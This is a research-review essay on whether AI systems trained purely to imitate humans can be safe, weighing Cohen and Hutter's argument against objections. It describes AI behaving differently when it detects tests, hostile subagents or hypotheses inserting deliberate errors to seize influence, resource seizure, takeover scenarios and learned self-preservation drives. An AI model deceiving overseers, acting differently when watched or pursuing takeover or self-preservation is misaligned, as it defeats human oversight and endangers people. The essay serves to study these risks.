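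The objection about beliefs looks weak for language models, whose training text includes descriptions of how developers train and test AI. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) cite evidence that current systems can detect tests and change their behavior when they do. This shows that a network can acquire the knowledge a hostile subagent would need, but not that imitation alone would produce one, because most of these systems have also had reward training.

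Bengio and colleagues, who include Cohen, offer a different answer for a related kind of predictor. They group all possible predictors by how well they fit the training objective. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and C the most that training can multiply that share. The chance that training produces a dangerous predictor is then at most

C × R.

If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the chance is at most one in a million. They argue that R is tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. They expect C to be small because their training never favors a predictor for how its answers affect the world. But nobody has measured either number, and anyone who finds Hubinger's scenario plausible will doubt that C is small. Deceptive imitation remains possible, though nobody has shown why training on recordings alone would favor it.

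### Hostile hypotheses inside a predictor

Paul Christiano's 2016 argument concerns an ideal Bayesian predictor, like the imitator that treats every possible program as a candidate. The predictor favors shorter programs, a preference called the Solomonoff prior, or universal prior. Some short programs simulate whole universes, and intelligent beings may evolve in them. As Mark Xu explains in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, such beings might try to influence the predictions of anyone who uses the prior. They could make their universe output exactly the data the predictor has seen, then insert a deliberate error at a critical moment. For an imitator, the error would be an action that no human would take, chosen to serve the beings' interests.

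How much weight the predictor gives this possibility depends on the length of the programs. A program that models the true source of the recordings has to describe the laws of our universe and then specify where in it the recordings come from. Christiano thinks specifying the location takes enough bits that beings who search for important predictors could provide a shorter explanation.

Cohen and Hutter reply that the beings have to specify the location too. A program could run whatever procedure the beings use to choose an important world and a place in it, without simulating the beings themselves. That program would be shorter, and nothing would lead it to insert errors. They add that if the explanation with the beings were simpler, we should believe it about our own lives.

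Cohen (2021), in *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like*, adds that the beings can't tell which events in their universe the program outputs. In his example, the program has 80 output instructions, each of which could write a 0, write a 1 or do nothing. That makes 3^80 (about 10^38) possibilities, and no amount of intelligence would help the beings find the right one.

Christiano replied in the comments that the beings could cover many possibilities at once, for example by writing the data in star-sized clumps of matter or sending it out at extremely high energies. He thinks a simple output rule is more likely to pick up signals like these than the data from one particular camera on Earth. The beings could also decide to attempt this with a probability of only 1%, which would add about 7 bits to the explanation. Cohen objected that each such step replaces sensible behavior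 with luck, and that describing that luck would use up the bits the beings had saved.

Neither persuaded the other. *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* raises the further difficulty that no program can compute the universal prior exactly, so the beings couldn't use it themselves or simulate anyone else who does, at least in a strict sense.

A real neural network doesn't compute this prior either, and it has far too little computing power to simulate the history of a universe. The argument is therefore a weak reason to fear the imitators people are likely to build, and Cohen and Hutter report that Christiano himself considers it only possibly correct for them. It matters more to the theory of imitators that ask for help, because the number of questions they need depends on how much weight the dangerous candidates have.

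### Three shorter arguments

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that good prediction requires deciding what to think about, and that the part of a predictor that makes those decisions might seize resources to predict better. Cohen and Hutter reply that this part has only ever affected the computation around it. A model in which its actions affect only that computation explains everything it has observed, and is simpler than one that includes the outside world.

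In 2023, Yudkowsky argued that a system able to simulate a person's reasoning about means and ends must contain such reasoning itself. Cohen and Hutter accept this but point out that a plan has no effect until something carries it out. Without sending any emails, a subroutine can work out which ones a person would send to get computers built. If developers connect the imitator to an email account, it will send the emails that a human would have written.

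The third argument comes from a story that Gwern Branwen published in 2022. In it, a language model concludes that it is the superintelligent AI in a takeover story, and plays the part. Cohen and Hutter answer that human authors don't know how to take over the real world, so a faithful continuation of their stories won't contain a plan that works.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives some support to the story's starting point. It describes language models as learning to simulate many characters, and later training as developing one of them into the assistant that users meet. It recommends adding good AI characters to the training data. Cohen and Hutter's reply still applies to a takeover, but not to harm that human authors know how to cause. For example, a simulated villain might produce a working computer virus if the human author being imitated could write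 one.

### Copying actions or pursuing goals

The safety argument applies only to a system that copies what people do. An imitator could instead work out what the expert wants and pursue that. Christiano compares the two approaches in his Arbital post *Elaborations on apprenticeship learning*.

He calls the goal-seeking approach liberal. The learner needs assumptions about what people might want and a model of the limits that stop them from getting it. It can then outperform the expert by methods she would never use. But if it has misread her goals, it may do something she would hate, and its behavior offers no reassurance because it was never supposed to match hers.

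In the conservative approach, the learner tries to do at least as well as the expert according to every goal in a large class, which effectively forces it to copy the expert closely. Christiano uses this version because he doesn't trust inferred goals as a measure of behavior very different from the expert's. The drawback is that a human must first be able to do the task in much the same way.

Close copying can also fail when the learner lacks some of the expert's abilities. Arbital's *Against mimicry*, another of Christiano's posts, gives the example of a person who stacks blocks in three seconds and succeeds 95% of the time, while the pile collapses on the other 5% of attempts. A robot imitating her needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock them over just as she does.

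By many natural measures of similarity, a robot that always fails is the best copy of the demonstrator, even though slow success is the outcome everyone wants. The demonstrator fails 5% of the time, so always failing gives a reverse KL divergence of about 3. She never stacks blocks slowly, so any chance of slow success makes the divergence infinite.

Christiano concludes that real imitators may do things the user wouldn't, and that a guarantee against this wouldn't be desirable. One remedy is to have people rate how well the robot's actions achieve the intended behavior and train it to maximize the ratings, but this again gives the robot a reward it could exploit. Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway* looks for a way to combine copying with approval, since practical systems may be very strong in some respects and worse than people in others. If the demonstrator knows what the robot can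 do, she can also adapt, for example by stacking slowly herself.

A system can be extremely capable without being able to copy people accurately. The example of a robot that keeps dropping blocks therefore matters for Cohen and Hutter's second premise, even though such a robot is no threat to humanity.

### When the demonstrator is an AI

If the demonstrator is an AI system, human history is no longer evidence about how a faithful copy would behave. The system's own record is short, and it may have behaved well only because it had no opportunity to behave badly. Reward training may also have shaped the system's goals. If so, the copy can acquire those goals without receiving any reward itself, even from data that looks harmless.

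Engineers would therefore need separate evidence that the demonstrator is safe. If a human demonstrates with an AI assistant, that evidence would need to cover the pair, because the imitator learns from what they do together.

### Many fast copies of one person

A perfect copy of one person, running at human speed, is about as dangerous as that person. If a company instead ran 10,000 copies, each 100 times as fast, they would do about 2,700 years of human work every day. They could also share a purpose more closely than the people in any human organization. The group would have abilities that no demonstrator had, even if every copy were a perfect imitation.

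Rare behavior also becomes frequent across many copies. If the person has a one-in-a-million chance of doing something terrible on any given day, the chance over 60 years is about 2%. Together, the copies accumulate a million days of experience every day, so we should expect about one such act a day. The bounds on rare events for imitators that ask for help don't prevent this, because they keep an imitator close to its demonstrator without making the demonstrator safer.

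The copies may also fail together, because they imitate the same person and, in the same situation, are likely to accept or reject a bad plan for the same reasons. A committee of different people can include someone who refuses to go along with it.

### Unfamiliar situations with nobody to ask

An imitator with great power would be in a situation that no recording covers, and without expert queries it would have to extrapolate. Even a perfect copy of a person might not be safe there. A commenter on *Just Imitate Humans?* shares the concern that humans may be unsafe in extreme or unusual circumstances, and that imitations of them would be too. A person who suddenly thought a hundred times faster than everyone else might change in ways that nobody could predict from her earlier life.

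Most mistakes in unfamiliar situations wouldn't lead to a takeover, though. A single bad prediction can crash a car, but seizing control of humanity would take a long series of actions that all serve the same end, which ordinary errors are unlikely to produce by chance. Extinction would require something more systematic, such as Krueger's planner or Hubinger's subagent. The lack of expert queries therefore poses a more immediate risk of ordinary accidents than of extinction.

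### Harmful demonstrators

Cohen and Hutter say that very few humans would accept extinction, but a model trained on the writing of millions of people learns to imitate the exceptions too. A user could ask it to continue a text by a mass murderer, and a good imitator would do so accurately. Human-level ability limits the harm one such imitation can do, but running many fast copies would remove much of that protection.

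Ordinary people also have motives that may be dangerous in a very capable system. Bengio and colleagues argue that a model that imitates human writing plausibly learns drives such as self-preservation, and that training on human approval makes the problem worse.

They propose to train a predictor that doesn't imitate. A program first rewrites most sentences in the training text as records that somebody made a claim. For example, "This drug is safe" becomes "the manufacturer wrote that this drug is safe". The predictor then estimates the probability that the drug is safe, using the manufacturer's statement as one piece of evidence. When a text expresses a wish to survive, the predictor has to explain why someone wrote it, but doesn't need to adopt the wish.

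A separate program would use these predictions and withhold an answer if the predicted probability of harm is too high. This separates knowledge about people from the tendency to act like them, which an ordinary imitator can't do. But the paper only lists requirements for the rewriting step and doesn't provide a working method. Its safety argument also doesn't cover deliberate misuse or honest mistakes.

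### Whether pure imitation can compete

Even a safe imitator would do little to reduce the danger from reward-trained systems if developers still preferred those. Byrnes (2026), in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, argues that pure imitation has a basic limit. A teenager who keeps learning for 20 years can become a world expert with new ways of thinking, and Byrnes doubts that a model can learn to do this by imitation.

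Byrnes gives the example of a program that learns an Atari game by trial and error over a million steps, changing its own parameters as it goes. Engineers train a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the program's moves throughout this process, then freeze the transformer's parameters. To keep improving at the game as the program did, the transformer would have to reproduce the effects of millions of parameter changes without changing any of its own. An ideal imitator with unlimited computing power could do this by running the original learning program internally, but Byrnes thinks no practical transformer could.

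He expects language models to imitate a person as they are today, or as they would be after a month of studying existing mathematics, because the training data already cover what that person would learn. He doesn't expect them to imitate someone who spends years building a field that the data don't contain. He suggests a test, which nobody has run, of training a model on text with all traces of linear algebra removed and then giving it the textbooks to read. He predicts that the model wouldn't be able to build on them.

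One commenter replied that a model can build up knowledge without changing its parameters by writing itself clear explanations of new concepts and starting from them later. Byrnes answered that these notes are just more text, which the model has to make sense of afresh for every token it writes. He thinks no explanation of an advanced concept could be clear enough for that.

The commenter thought reinforcement learning could teach a model to write notes that it understands quickly, but acknowledged that current models are bad at this. He added that automating AI research may not require much new learning, because models already know so much from training. Others pointed to methods that quickly turn new documents into parameter changes.

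Some of these replies rely on methods that would make a system more capable but go beyond pure imitation. If reinforcement learning teaches the model to take notes, the third premise of the safety argument fails. If another learning process updates the model's parameters during use, its behavior may drift away from that of the people it copied. Byrnes claims only that imitation alone won't teach language models to learn as people do, not that they can't become superintelligent. The strongest current models have had reward training, so their achievements don't settle whether imitation alone would be enough.

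Christiano proposes a way to get beyond human ability while still relying on imitation, which he calls bootstrapping. A person does a task with the help of AI assistants, and a new system learns to imitate the whole team. That system then assists the person on harder tasks, and the process repeats. In chess, for example, the assistants might evaluate moves and point out important considerations, and the player would demonstrate how to do those jobs as well as choose a move.

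With each round of bootstrapping, the assumption that the demonstrator is human holds slightly less well, and each generation can copy errors from the one before. Christiano also notes that in some domains bootstrapping would amount to ordinary reinforcement learning with an expensive human in the loop. Bootstrapping is worthwhile only if the human contributes something that the automatic process lacks.

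Cohen and Hutter's argument doesn't depend on imitators winning this competition. They want regulators to restrict systems that plan over the long term, and not to delay those restrictions by bundling them with burdensome rules for safer algorithms. If imitators turn out to be much less capable than those systems, the restrictions would be harder to maintain, because developers would gain more by breaking them.
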